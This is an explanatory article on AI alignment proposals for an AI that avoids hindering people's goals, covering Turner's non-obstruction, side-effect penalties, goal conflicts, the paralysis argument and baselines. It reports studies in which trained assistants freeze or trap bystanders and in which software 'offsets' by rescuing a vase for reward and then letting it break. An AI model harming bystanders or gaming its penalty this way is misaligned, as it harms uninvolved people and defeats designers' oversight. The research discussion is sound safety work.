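# How an AI meant not to hinder others can act when people's goals conflict

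## What does it mean for an AI to hinder someone's goals?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. One family of proposals in this field sets a modest target. Designers would give an AI the aim of limiting the damage it does to other agents' pursuit of their goals, rather than teach it what is good for everyone. An agent is anyone or anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, and an affected agent is one whose prospects can change because of what the AI does or fails to do. The proposal is easiest to state for an AI that deals with a single person. But people share roads, rivers and budgets with others who want different things, so an AI that avoids hindering one person may hinder another.

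### From changes in the world to losses for people

The idea grew out of work on side effects. A designer who tells a robot to carry a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and the robot knocks the vase over because its instructions concern only the box. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, considered a general remedy of penalising the machine for any change to its environment or limiting how much it may change. The paper also pointed out that such a machine would resist change from every other source, including the actions of other agents. For example, a robot that protects a living room against all change would stop its owner from redecorating.

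A penalty on harm to people avoids that problem, at least in principle. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The paper adds to the software's own reward a term for how well others can expect to do once the software has finished. One version of the term counts only losses. It uses value functions, each of which scores a state of the world by the return somebody can expect from that state onwards. For each value function V, the software receives the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Its reward falls if it leaves others worse off than they were, but it earns nothing extra for leaving them better off. The paper notes that the software might still do some harm and then just enough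 good to make up for it.

An agent's attainable utility, a term from alignment researcher Alex Turner, is how well the agent can expect to achieve its own goal, given its abilities and what the AI does. A setback is a fall in attainable utility relative to a baseline, which is the situation against which the AI's effect is compared. In the loss-counting reward, the baseline is the state at the start. People can suffer a setback without losing anything they already have. For example, if a manager's scheduling assistant books the last free meeting room for the week, her colleagues' calendars stay the same, but they are less likely to get their own work done.

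### Turner's condition

In 2020 Turner put the aim of keeping out of the way into a single condition, which he called non-obstruction. Picture a game between one human and an AI, in which the human moves first and decides whether to switch the AI on. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if

$$V_P^{\,pol(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi_{AI}) \;\geq\; V_P^{\,pol(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi_{AI}) \quad \text{for every } P \in S.$$

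The symbols mean the following.

- P is a goal, in the form of a payoff function: it attaches a number to every way in which the game can end.
- pol(P) is the plan that the human would follow if P were her goal. It takes her as she is, with whatever skill she has.
- π with the subscript AI is the AI's policy, the rule that settles what it does in each situation.
- V is the payoff, by the standard of P, that the human can expect when she follows her plan and the AI follows its policy. "On" and "off" are the points in the game from which one starts counting.

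Both sides of the inequality are utilities the human can attain, and the baseline is the case where the AI is off. The inequality means that switching the AI on does not lower the human's attainable utility for any goal in the set.

Turner's own example is a very small game. If the human leaves the AI off, she picks between donuts and dogs. If she switches it on, the AI picks, and it can also choose pancakes, which she can't get alone. Suppose the AI's policy leads to pancakes, and she values dogs at 10, pancakes at 6 and donuts at 4 (Turner gave no numbers). She would get 10 by leaving the AI off and choosing dogs, but gets only 6 with it on, so the AI obstructs her goal even though she likes pancakes more than donuts. If she had valued pancakes above both alternatives, the same policy would not have obstructed her goal. A policy that leads to donuts obstructs every goal that ranks dogs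 higher, and one that leads to dogs obstructs every goal that ranks donuts higher. Once S contains one goal that puts dogs first and another that puts donuts first, every policy obstructs at least one goal in S. Turner conceded that the game is unfair to the AI, which has no way to avoid interfering.

In this example, the human cannot act once the AI is on. Suppose instead that the AI, once on, adds pancakes to the menu and lets her choose. She now picks the best of three outcomes instead of the best of two, which cannot be worse for her under any payoff function. The AI behaves the same way whatever she wants, but her plan depends on her goal, so her goal still affects the result. An AI can therefore avoid hindering a very wide range of goals without finding out which one is hers.

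Turner added some reasonable qualifications. The inequality may allow a tiny loss, and one should calculate attainable utilities over a limited period, such as a year. The set S should exclude silly goals, since activating any AI defeats the goal that nobody ever activates one. The condition also concerns what would actually happen, so an AI with excellent intentions but clumsy methods can fail it.

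Turner offered this as a way to understand corrigibility. In his usage, an AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it by changing its policy and does not manipulate them. Turner claimed that people want corrigibility mainly so that designers who have made a mistake can still get what they want. But corrigibility does not guarantee non-obstruction, or the reverse. An AI that would let people correct it, but acts too fast for them to do so in time, is corrigible and may still obstruct them. An AI that goes into hiding, replaces the little energy it used and later destroys itself does not obstruct anyone, even though people cannot correct it.

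Turner did not propose that an AI search for actions satisfying the inequality. When a critic objected to non-obstruction as a design, he answered that it was no more an approach to solving alignment than Kepler's laws are an approach to reaching the moon. People also disagree about whether non-obstruction would be desirable. Carey and Everitt (2023) later analysed it in *Human Control*, alongside a formal variant of corrigibility that they call shutdown instructability.

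### One person's possible goals and many people's actual goals

The goals in Turner's set are alternatives that one person might have. She will pursue only one, and the inequality applies to each goal separately, assuming she has that goal and acts on it. Two directly opposed goals can therefore both satisfy it. Turner's example was an AI that gives someone a lot of money and shuts itself off. As long as she spends it sensibly, the money would help her campaign for a footbridge in her town if she wanted one, or against it if she opposed it.

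Now suppose that Ana wants the footbridge, Ben wants to stop it, and the AI gives each of them the same sum, which they can use to compete over the town's decision. Let p be the chance that the town builds the bridge, and score a goal as 1 if it is achieved and 0 if not. Ana's expected score is p and Ben's is 1 − p, so the two always add up to 1. If the money raises p by 0.1, Ben suffers a setback of 0.1, even though he is richer. The AI can avoid setting back either of them only by leaving p unchanged.

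Stavrianos, in a research project mentored by Turner, proved a more general result about conflicts of this kind. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same total, c, however the game goes. A player's power here is the highest reward she could expect given how the others are actually playing, averaged over the goals she might have. No player's actual reward can exceed what her best reply would bring, so the players' powers add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only when everyone is already playing a best reply to everyone else (a Nash equilibrium). Two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's blunders. Better players make fewer blunders to exploit, and when nobody makes mistakes, one player can gain power only at another's expense.

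The theorem covers pure conflict. Stavrianos suspects that at the other extreme, where all the players want the same thing, everyone can have as much power as possible at once, and leaves the cases in between for later work. Most real situations fall in between, where the amount of conflict depends partly on the AI.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that an AI can hinder one person by helping another. The researchers simulated small grids in which an assistant moves boxes to help a user while a bystander pursues its own goals. They measured each agent's influence by its empowerment, which is how much information its actions carry about the state of the world some steps later. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the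 generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate still varied a great deal when the researchers kept the layouts fixed and changed only the assistant's objective.

In these toy worlds, the bystanders do not adapt, and the assistant's training gave it no reason to avoid hindering them, so the percentages don't indicate how often a considerate AI would have the same problem. Empowerment also differs from attainable utility. Someone whose wish comes true whatever she does has maximum attainable utility but no empowerment.

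### The canal gate

In a simple example with invented numbers, an AI controls a canal gate that waters the fields of two farmers, A and B. It can do one of four things.

| Option | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Change from a shut gate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate shut | 6 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| Open it fully | 3 | 9 | −3, +7 |
| Open it halfway | 5 | 6 | −1, +4 |
| Keep it shut and mend a leak | 6 | 3 | 0, +1 |

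Each payoff is the farmer's attainable utility for the goal of a good harvest if the AI takes that option. For now, we make the large assumption that the numbers are comparable between people, so that a point means as much to A as to B.

The table records only goals. A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about, and A's goal is a harvest. An interest is something that makes an agent's life go better whether or not the agent pursues it. Clean drinking water is in a farmer's interest even if he never thinks about it. A right is a claim on how others behave. If a deed entitles A to a share of the canal's water, others violate his right by taking that share, even in a wet year when he would not have missed it.

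If the shut gate is the baseline, mending the leak is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one agent better off. Opening the gate, halfway or fully, sets A back. A different baseline would change who counts as having lost. If we apply Turner's inequality to each farmer's actual goal, with the shut gate in the place of "off", only leaving everything alone and mending the leak pass. B then gets 2 or 3 when he could have had 6 or 9.

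The loss-counting reward has much the same result. Suppose each farmer's value function has a weight of one half. Leaving the gate shut scores 4, and so does mending the leak, because the reward doesn't count B's extra point. Opening the gate halfway scores 3.5 and opening it fully scores 2.5. An AI with this reward has no reason to mend the leak, and it will not take one point from A to give B four. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also have a version of the reward that counts gains in full. It scores the shut gate at 4, mending the leak at 4.5, opening halfway at 5.5 and opening fully at 6, so the AI opens the gate fully and A's harvest falls by half.

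They remark that the value functions in their formula may belong to different agents or may be guesses about a single agent. The table could therefore also describe one farmer who has planted one of two crops, each equally likely, and has not told the AI which. Opening the gate fully raises what she can expect from 4 to 6, and she might well agree to it, since the possible loss and the possible gain are both hers. With two farmers, the average is still 6, but one man certainly loses three points and the other certainly gains seven. The weight of one half, which was a probability for the single farmer, is now a judgement about how much A and B each matter, and the AI cannot get that judgement from better forecasts.

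A more recent design, from Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), distinguishes the two cases. It treats a goal as the set of world states in which the person would count it as achieved. Her capability for that goal is roughly her chance of achieving it, discounted for delay, while other people pursue their own goals. The AI measures a person's power by adding up her capabilities over all her possible goals, without inferring which goals she actually has, and only then combines the power of different people.

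The rules for the two steps treat inequality in opposite ways. Within one person, Heitzig and Potham favour reliability. They suggest squaring the capabilities before adding them, so that chances of 0.9 and 0.1 at two goals count for more than 0.5 at each (0.82 against 0.5). Between people they favour equality, and a shift of power from the stronger person to the weaker one raises the total so long as it does not reverse their positions. An AI may reasonably give up one of Ana's possible goals to secure another of hers, but the same reasoning does not justify giving up Ben's goal to secure one of Ana's.

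## Does every choice, including doing nothing, hinder somebody?

To say that every choice hinders somebody means that each option open to the AI sets back at least one affected agent, though not necessarily the same one each time. The two farmers at the canal seem to put the AI in this position, because they want opposite things from the gate.

A setback is a fall below a baseline, so nobody can check the claim before choosing one. Write u with the subscript i for agent i's attainable utility under an option o, and b with the same subscript for that agent's baseline. The claim is then

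$$\text{for every option } o \text{ there is an agent } i \text{ such that } u_i(o) < b_i.$$

Suppose the baseline is inaction, with the gate left shut, which gives A 6 points and B 2. If the AI leaves the gate shut, A and B get those same points, so it sets back neither of them, and the claim that every choice hinders somebody is false. The claim is false for any point values whenever the baseline results from an option the AI could choose, because choosing that option leaves everyone exactly as well off as the baseline does.

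Now compare each farmer with the best that the AI could do for him, which is 6 for A and 9 for B.

| Option | A's shortfall from 6 | B's shortfall from 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate shut | 0 | 7 |
| Open it fully | 3 | 0 |
| Open it halfway | 1 | 3 |
| Keep it shut and mend a leak | 0 | 6 |

Every row contains a shortfall, so the claim is true. Doing nothing now causes the largest shortfall in the table. But the AI cannot give A 6 and B 9 at once, so this baseline is impossible to meet.

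In an intermediate case, where A's baseline is 5 and B's is 6, opening the gate halfway satisfies both, so it hinders nobody. If B's baseline rises to 7, no option satisfies both, so every option hinders somebody. In general, every option hinders somebody exactly when no option gives everyone at least their baseline. We can't determine by arithmetic which baseline an AI ought to use.

### When interests conflict

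Research on software agents has a definition of conflict that matches the stricter comparison. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, define a conflict of interests as a situation in which no combination of the agents' possible actions maximises everyone's utility. Let arg max u stand for the set of combinations that give an agent its highest utility. There is a conflict if these sets have no member in common:

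$$\arg\max u_0 \,\cap\, \dots \,\cap\, \arg\max u_n = \varnothing.$$

(The formula in the paper has "≠" where the wording requires "=".) The same test works for the AI's options at the canal. A does best if the AI leaves the gate shut or mends the leak, and B does best only if the AI opens the gate fully. No option is best for both, so their interests conflict.

This sets a low bar for conflict. In an example from the paper, two vehicles reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. Each gets a utility of 1 if it goes first. The slower vehicle gets 0.9 if it waits, and the faster one gets 0.8, because it would have to wait longer. Each would rather go first, so they have a conflict of interests, even though only a short delay is at stake.

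Kampik and colleagues recognised that their definition covers many situations most societies would not treat as conflicts. For example, one agent might have to accept a large loss just to improve things for another. They therefore added a second, "pragmatic" definition, in which each agent has a rule for deciding which combinations of actions are acceptable, based on its utility and on values that all the agents share. An agent faces a conflict only if no combination that is best for it is acceptable to everyone. If the slower vehicle finds a short wait acceptable, the faster one can go first without a conflict. However, Kampik and colleagues offer no general method for writing these rules, so the designer still has to decide which losses people should accept.

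### Coase on reciprocal harm

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that restraining someone who causes harm also does harm: "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." One of his examples was a confectioner whose noisy machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor and hurt the confectioner. Economists had usually asked how to restrain a business that harms its neighbours, such as a factory that produces smoke. They recommended making the owner pay for the damage, taxing the smoke or keeping factories out of residential areas. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious of the two harms.

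Coase illustrated this with a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. The first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second another two tons, and the third another three. A ton is worth $1. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, keeping a third steer costs him $3. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 not to keep the third steer, so he gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he will keep it only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. As long as bargaining costs nothing, liability does not affect the size of the herd, but it does determine who bears the crop loss, which is $6 a year with three steers.

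Coase's argument shows that protecting one party usually means some loss for the other, but not that every arrangement hinders somebody relative to a single baseline. Silencing the confectioner's machines sets him back compared with being free to run them, and the noise sets the doctor back compared with a quiet street. If the quiet street is the baseline for both men, silencing the machines hinders neither. Each outcome harms one of them only if we give each man the baseline that suits him best, as with the 6 and the 9 at the canal. Coase thought that the law must first settle who is liable, because otherwise the parties have no starting point for bargaining.

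His argument still matters for an AI that assumes doing nothing has no downside. If the AI keeps the gate shut to save A three points, B misses out on seven. This is a downside of the decision, whether or not it counts as hindering B.

### Helping a user at a bystander's expense

In their grid study, Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's loss of empowerment by comparing the trained assistant with a reference assistant:

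$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{ref}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

Here J_B is the bystander's empowerment added up over a full simulation run, with later steps counting slightly less. The two policies are those of the reference assistant and the trained assistant. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander, who would have had more influence alongside the reference assistant.

Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this happens. They call an action a local tradeoff if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's, each by at least a certain amount. The trained assistant may take such actions more often than the reference assistant does. If that excess, multiplied by the bystander's minimum loss per action, is greater than everything the bystander gains from other differences between the two assistants, the bystander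 ends up disempowered.

The proof is almost trivial, since it assumes a limit on the bystander's gains and subtracts those gains from the losses. But the theorem makes the useful point that the availability of tradeoffs does not by itself disempower anyone, and that the effect depends on how often the assistant takes them.

#### The experiment

The grids were five squares by five and had walls as well as boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, scored one point for reaching it and then got a new goal elsewhere. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. In each layout they trained the assistant on two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, which does not require knowing the user's goal. The other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it.

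The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. The standard errors range from 2 to 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

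A more capable assistant sometimes did less damage. When the assistant could move any box from anywhere, the rate under the empowerment objective fell from 56 to 31 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. The choice of objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones.

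The difference was greatest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. The researchers hypothesize that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already accounts for those movements and gains little by stopping them.

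To see how the harm came about, the researchers looked at runs from the layouts with the most disempowerment. They found a different mechanism at each level of capability:

- An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the run.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow passage and stood in it. This did not happen in every training run.
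- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant had no reason to move the box that blocked the way out.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

#### What the comparison leaves open

The bystander in the corner matters most for the question of inaction. The assistant neither put the bystander there nor did anything to keep it there. The bystander still counts as disempowered because the reference assistant moves at random and will sometimes shift the box by accident. If the reference had been an assistant that never acts, leaving the box alone would not have counted as disempowering the bystander. As with the shut gate, whether an omission sets somebody back depends on what we assume the AI would otherwise have done.

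A random reference can also make a trained assistant look better than it is. If the random assistant can freeze people, it will presumably freeze the bystander now and then for no reason. A trained assistant that does so less often will look harmless by comparison, even though the bystander might have been better off with no assistant. This may partly explain the 27 percent. Someone deciding whether to install an assistant would usually want to compare it with having none, and these percentages do not provide that comparison.

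The rates should be interpreted cautiously for other reasons too. Any fall in empowerment, however small, satisfies the definition. The program that generated the layouts was designed to start the user in a spot with few ways out and put boxes beside it, so the layouts are not a random sample even of small grids. The researchers also simplified the measurement by trying each of an agent's possible next moves, letting everyone move at random after that, and recording where the agent was after three steps. This leaves out how a trained assistant would have responded during those steps.

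The rates also do not show that the harm was unavoidable. The bystander was no worse off in 4 percent of layouts under the worst combination of capability and objective, and in 73 percent under the best. Yang and colleagues report that assistants chose actions that helped the user at the bystander's expense even when mutually beneficial actions were available. One would expect this of a machine that has no reason to care about the bystander.

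The researchers then used a separate set of 110 layouts to train an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. In those 106, the summed objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of cases and had no significant effect in the rest. It also raised the bystander's reward but significantly reduced the user's.

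Whether the new assistant hindered the user again depends on what it is compared with. It served the user less well than an assistant devoted only to the user. But in one layout the researchers describe in detail, both the user and the bystander had more empowerment and reward than with a random assistant, so the new assistant hindered neither of them by the study's standard for disempowerment. The trial gave the two people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

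### Doing harm and allowing it

Even if everyone agrees that the bystander would be better off if the assistant moved the box, it may still seem wrong to say that the assistant harms anybody by leaving it alone. Many moral philosophers accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing an equal harm. *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh, 2020) traces the modern discussion back at least to Philippa Foot in 1967, and the doctrine's name to Warren Quinn in 1989.

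Under the doctrine, doing nothing would be the safest choice for an AI that is meant not to hinder others. Even if every option leaves somebody worse off than they might have been, an AI that does nothing would only be allowing those losses. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that this line of thought leads to an absurd conclusion. They claim that the usual principles of non-consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on more than how good its outcome is, require people to do as little as possible for their whole lives.

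#### Unforeseeable effects

The argument starts from the long-term effects of ordinary actions. Someone who drives to the supermarket for milk slightly delays other drivers. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born. Everything that child does is an indirect result of the drive, including having children and affecting when other people have theirs.

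One trip may not change who is born, but MacAskill and Mogensen think there is a significant risk that it will. The effects grow over time. Some of the new people will cause fatal car accidents, and other accidents will not happen because the drivers who would have caused them were never born. The person buying milk cannot foresee any of this and has no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones.

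MacAskill and Mogensen compare driving to the supermarket with shaking a sealed box that holds a pair of magic dice, the Dice of Fortuna. Nobody knows how many sides the dice have. If the result is below average, you save someone's life; otherwise, you kill someone. Either way, you get a dollar. They think a non-consequentialist must refuse to shake the box, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving one person makes up for the chance of killing another. Driving to the supermarket is much the same gamble, with groceries in place of the dollar.

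Leaving the dice alone neither kills nor saves anyone, but staying at home changes who dies in accidents. The argument therefore works only if there is a reason to treat the deaths that follow from going out as worse than those that follow from staying in.

#### The two asymmetries

The doctrine of doing and allowing supplies part of that reason. If you go out, you help cause the later deaths, but if you stay in, you merely allow them. However, going out also produces benefits, which might make up for the harms.

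A case from Foot suggests that not every choice hinders somebody. You are driving to save five people from the tide, and the only road is a narrow path with someone on it who cannot get out of the way. Most people think it would be wrong to run her over. The doctrine of doing and allowing does not fully explain why, because driving on would also actively help the five. The philosopher Shelly Kagan concluded that non-consequentialists need a second principle, which MacAskill and Mogensen call the harm-benefit asymmetry: the reason against harming someone is stronger than the reason to benefit someone else by the same amount.

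MacAskill and Mogensen reject a matching principle that defenders of ordinary life might hope for, which says it is better to bring about a benefit yourself than to let it happen. In their example, you have a vial of medicine and can either use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. Clearly you should let the other person have it, so there is no special value in doing the good yourself.

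Simple algebra shows how the parts of the argument combine (the notation is not theirs). Suppose that, whether you go out or stay in, N unforeseeable harms and N unforeseeable benefits may occur, each of size h and probability q. Going out also brings a certain benefit g, such as the milk. A harm you do counts k times as much as one you allow, where k is greater than 1. Benefits count the same either way.

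$$\text{Going out: } g + Nqh - kNqh \qquad\qquad \text{Staying in: } Nqh - Nqh = 0$$

Going out is better only if g is greater than (k − 1)Nqh. Since N is enormous, almost no everyday benefit is large enough, even if k is only slightly above 1. Someone who sees no difference between doing and allowing harm sets k at 1, which makes the right-hand side zero, so the milk is a good enough reason to go.

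The conclusion is that you should, as far as possible, only allow things to happen. Hiding from the world would not help, since you would first have to travel to a shelter and stock it with food. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is so absurd that something in the standard view must be wrong.

Under the argument, staying at home can still hinder people. Some people will die because you stayed at home who would have lived if you had gone out. Each option leaves somebody worse off than the other would. Staying in ranks higher only because, under the doctrine, the people it leaves worse off have a weaker complaint.

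D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, similarly warns against defining a safe AI as one that never harms anyone in any way. Every action influences many later events, some of which will probably be harmful, so he doubts that an AI held to this standard could do anything. He calls an AI safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people, and leaves open what "unduly" means.

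### Ways to avoid paralysis

One natural response is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee. The philosopher James Lenman had earlier argued that these ordinarily make no difference to whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say which effects count as unforeseeable. If we ignored any outcome whose probability is below some fixed threshold, it would be permissible to press a button with a probability just under the threshold of killing one person, and also permissible if it had the same probability of killing a million, which can't be right. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but there are other ways to distinguish a remote accident from a known danger.

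Another response is that the driver has done no harm because the causal chain is too indirect, running through other people's free choices and events that nobody could trace. MacAskill and Mogensen offer a counterexample to each part. A trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator takes part in the killing, even though other people pull the triggers. And someone who presses a button on a mysterious machine, knowing that a person will die as a result, has killed that person however complicated the machinery is. But in both examples the agent knows what will happen, unlike the driver.

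*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more everyday example. You cut off another driver in traffic without knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank. He arrives a few minutes late, and the robbery goes slightly differently. You have affected which robbery takes place but not harmed the victims. The post suggests that changing which people are born is similar, since the people who would otherwise have been born would have had much the same mixture of good and bad effects. The comparison works well when the same people suffer the same loss either way, but less well when an accident kills someone who would otherwise still be alive.

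Another approach restricts the constraint to intended harm. According to the doctrine of double effect, harm that we intend, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than harm that we merely foresee as a side effect. The person buying milk doesn't intend any accidents. *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, a blog post from 2021, credits this suggestion to David O'Brien and points out a problem with it. The driver on the narrow path doesn't intend to kill anyone either, so the doctrine doesn't explain why it is wrong to run over one person to save five. Non-consequentialists who want to keep that verdict need a further principle, and the paralysis argument may then apply to that principle.

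#### Can staying still be a way of doing harm?

The argument also assumes that someone who stays still merely allows things to happen, which is not always true. In a case that MacAskill and Mogensen take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you do not merely allow her to die.

On Bennett's theory, roughly, you make something happen if most of the ways you could have moved would have prevented it, and you allow it if most of them would have made no difference. In the earthquake case, almost any movement would save the person underneath, so staying still counts as killing her. Someone who sits at home forever may also make a particular future happen, because almost anything else they could have done would have prevented that exact future, in which case staying still would have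 no advantage over acting.

MacAskill and Mogensen give two answers. First, the whole course of history may depend on your staying still even though no single event in it does, so you might still merely allow each death. Second, they doubt Bennett's theory. If a man lies daydreaming while dust settles on an electrical circuit and sets off a bomb, he seems to allow the explosion, although nearly any movement would have prevented it. They are not fully confident that the argument requires people to sit still, but if it does not, they expect it to require something almost as unattractive, such as following every impulse and never making plans.

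We therefore cannot tell from an AI's movements whether it is doing something or allowing it. Suppose the canal gate would swing open under the weight of the water unless the AI ran a motor to hold it shut. The gate does not move, but keeping it shut now looks much more like something the AI does to B.

#### How much more does harm count?

The forum post also objects that MacAskill and Mogensen never show that the harm-benefit asymmetry is strong enough to forbid ordinary actions. Having a child, too, leads to countless unforeseeable harms and benefits, yet most non-consequentialists think it is permissible. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* argues that they should therefore reject the paralysis argument as well. Perhaps most lives contain so much more good than bad that the benefits make up for the harms.

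That answer would help if an action only had to do enough good to make up for its harms. It helps less if the action has to be better than staying at home, as in the algebra above. If unforeseeable benefits are three times as large as unforeseeable harms, that is true whether you go out or stay in. The extra benefits cancel when you compare the two, leaving the extra weight on harms that you do.

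MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred response is to make g larger. Getting milk cannot outweigh the unforeseeable effects of a trip to the supermarket, but improving the whole long-term future might. Someone who works to prevent human extinction could therefore have a sufficient reason to act. The resulting morality is very demanding, because it would still forbid anything that does not serve the distant future. Non-consequentialists who accept this response would have to give up the common objection that consequentialism is too demanding.

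The response is doubtful even on its own terms. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* points out that anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes a long and terrible one more likely. If harms count for much more than benefits, even a small chance of suffering on that scale could outweigh the hoped-for good. People who work for the distant future would then be as paralysed as everyone else.

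#### Unruh's reply

Charlotte Unruh's reply seems more promising, because it changes the doctrine of doing and allowing only in the cases the paralysis argument relies on. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) argues that when behaviour does not increase anyone's risk of harm, judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A drive to the supermarket will affect who dies in accidents centuries from now, but as far as anyone can tell, it does not make any particular person more likely to die. In the algebra, k is 1 for these remote effects, so wanting milk can again be reason enough to make the drive. If you drive towards someone on a narrow path, you greatly increase her risk, so the usual constraint still applies.

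MacAskill and Mogensen had already considered a related idea, that an act is justifiable to everyone if nobody can expect to lose by it. They object with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance raises each person's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

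The case also challenges Unruh's view, but how seriously depends on when we assess the risk. On the day of the purchase, the ambulance makes everyone safer. When it is speeding towards a particular pedestrian, she is in much greater danger than if it stopped. A defender of Unruh's view could say that the constraint applies at that moment, and that it gives the town a reason not to buy a machine that will break the constraint. The defender would then have to explain why the later assessment should matter more than the earlier one, which everybody in town might have agreed to.

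Unruh's exception would let an AI disregard the remote and untraceable effects of its actions. It helps less with the canal, because the AI can predict that A will lose half his harvest if it opens the gate fully. Opening the gate raises A's risk, so the reason against doing harm still applies in full and has to be weighed against B's larger gain.

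## Worse off compared with what?

A loses half his harvest only if we use the shut gate as the baseline. Suppose the gate had stood half open for years, until a chain broke last night and it slipped shut. Yesterday A could expect 5 points and B 6. This morning the AI has the same four options with the same payoffs, but the gains and losses are quite different when we measure them from what A and B could expect yesterday.

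| Option | Change from a shut gate (A, B) | Change from yesterday (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the gate shut | 0, 0 | +1, −4 |
| Open it fully | −3, +7 | −2, +3 |
| Open it halfway | −1, +4 | 0, 0 |
| Keep it shut and mend a leak | 0, +1 | +1, −3 |

If the baseline is the shut gate, opening it halfway sets A back by one point. If the baseline is yesterday, leaving the gate shut sets B back by four points, and opening it halfway is the only option that sets nobody back. An AI that refuses to set anyone back would keep the gate shut in the first case and open it halfway in the second, even though the choice of baseline doesn't change the harvest that each option produces.

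Researchers who work on side effects have tried several baselines. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, pointed out that a penalty for side effects combines two separate choices: a baseline state, and a measure of how far the world has departed from it. At each step their software receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

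Here r is the software's reward for doing its task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state at the same moment, d measures the departure from the baseline, and β sets how heavily departures count. The paper's own measure of departure, relative reachability, is the average reduction in how easily the software can reach other states. It concerns what the software can do rather than what people can do, but most of the problems the paper found with baselines also arise when measuring what people can do.

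### The world as the AI found it

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the AI starts work. It suits a robot that carries a box across a room where nothing else moves. If a vase in the room was whole when the robot started and is now broken, the robot broke it.

When other things are moving, the same baseline gives the software a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small grid modelled on a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The software earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Without any penalty, it usually left the dish alone. With a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state, it removed the dish, because once the customer has eaten the sushi, the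 software can never get back to a state with sushi on the belt.

People's prospects also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI. Suppose C opens a fruit stall next to A's and takes half of his customers. A is now below his starting level, so an AI that must keep everyone at their starting level has a reason to get in C's way. The starting state also depends on when the AI was installed. The canal gate is half open in that state if the AI took over yesterday, but shut if it took over this morning.

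### The world in which the AI did nothing

To avoid penalising the AI for changes it did not cause, a designer can compare the actual world with the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the software no longer gains by removing it. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this comparison performed almost perfectly in the restaurant.

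The baseline failed in a second grid, where a vase travels along a belt and breaks at the end. The software earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it removed the vase, collected the points, and then put the vase back to break. The vase breaks in the baseline, where the software does nothing, so breaking it makes the actual world match the baseline again. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

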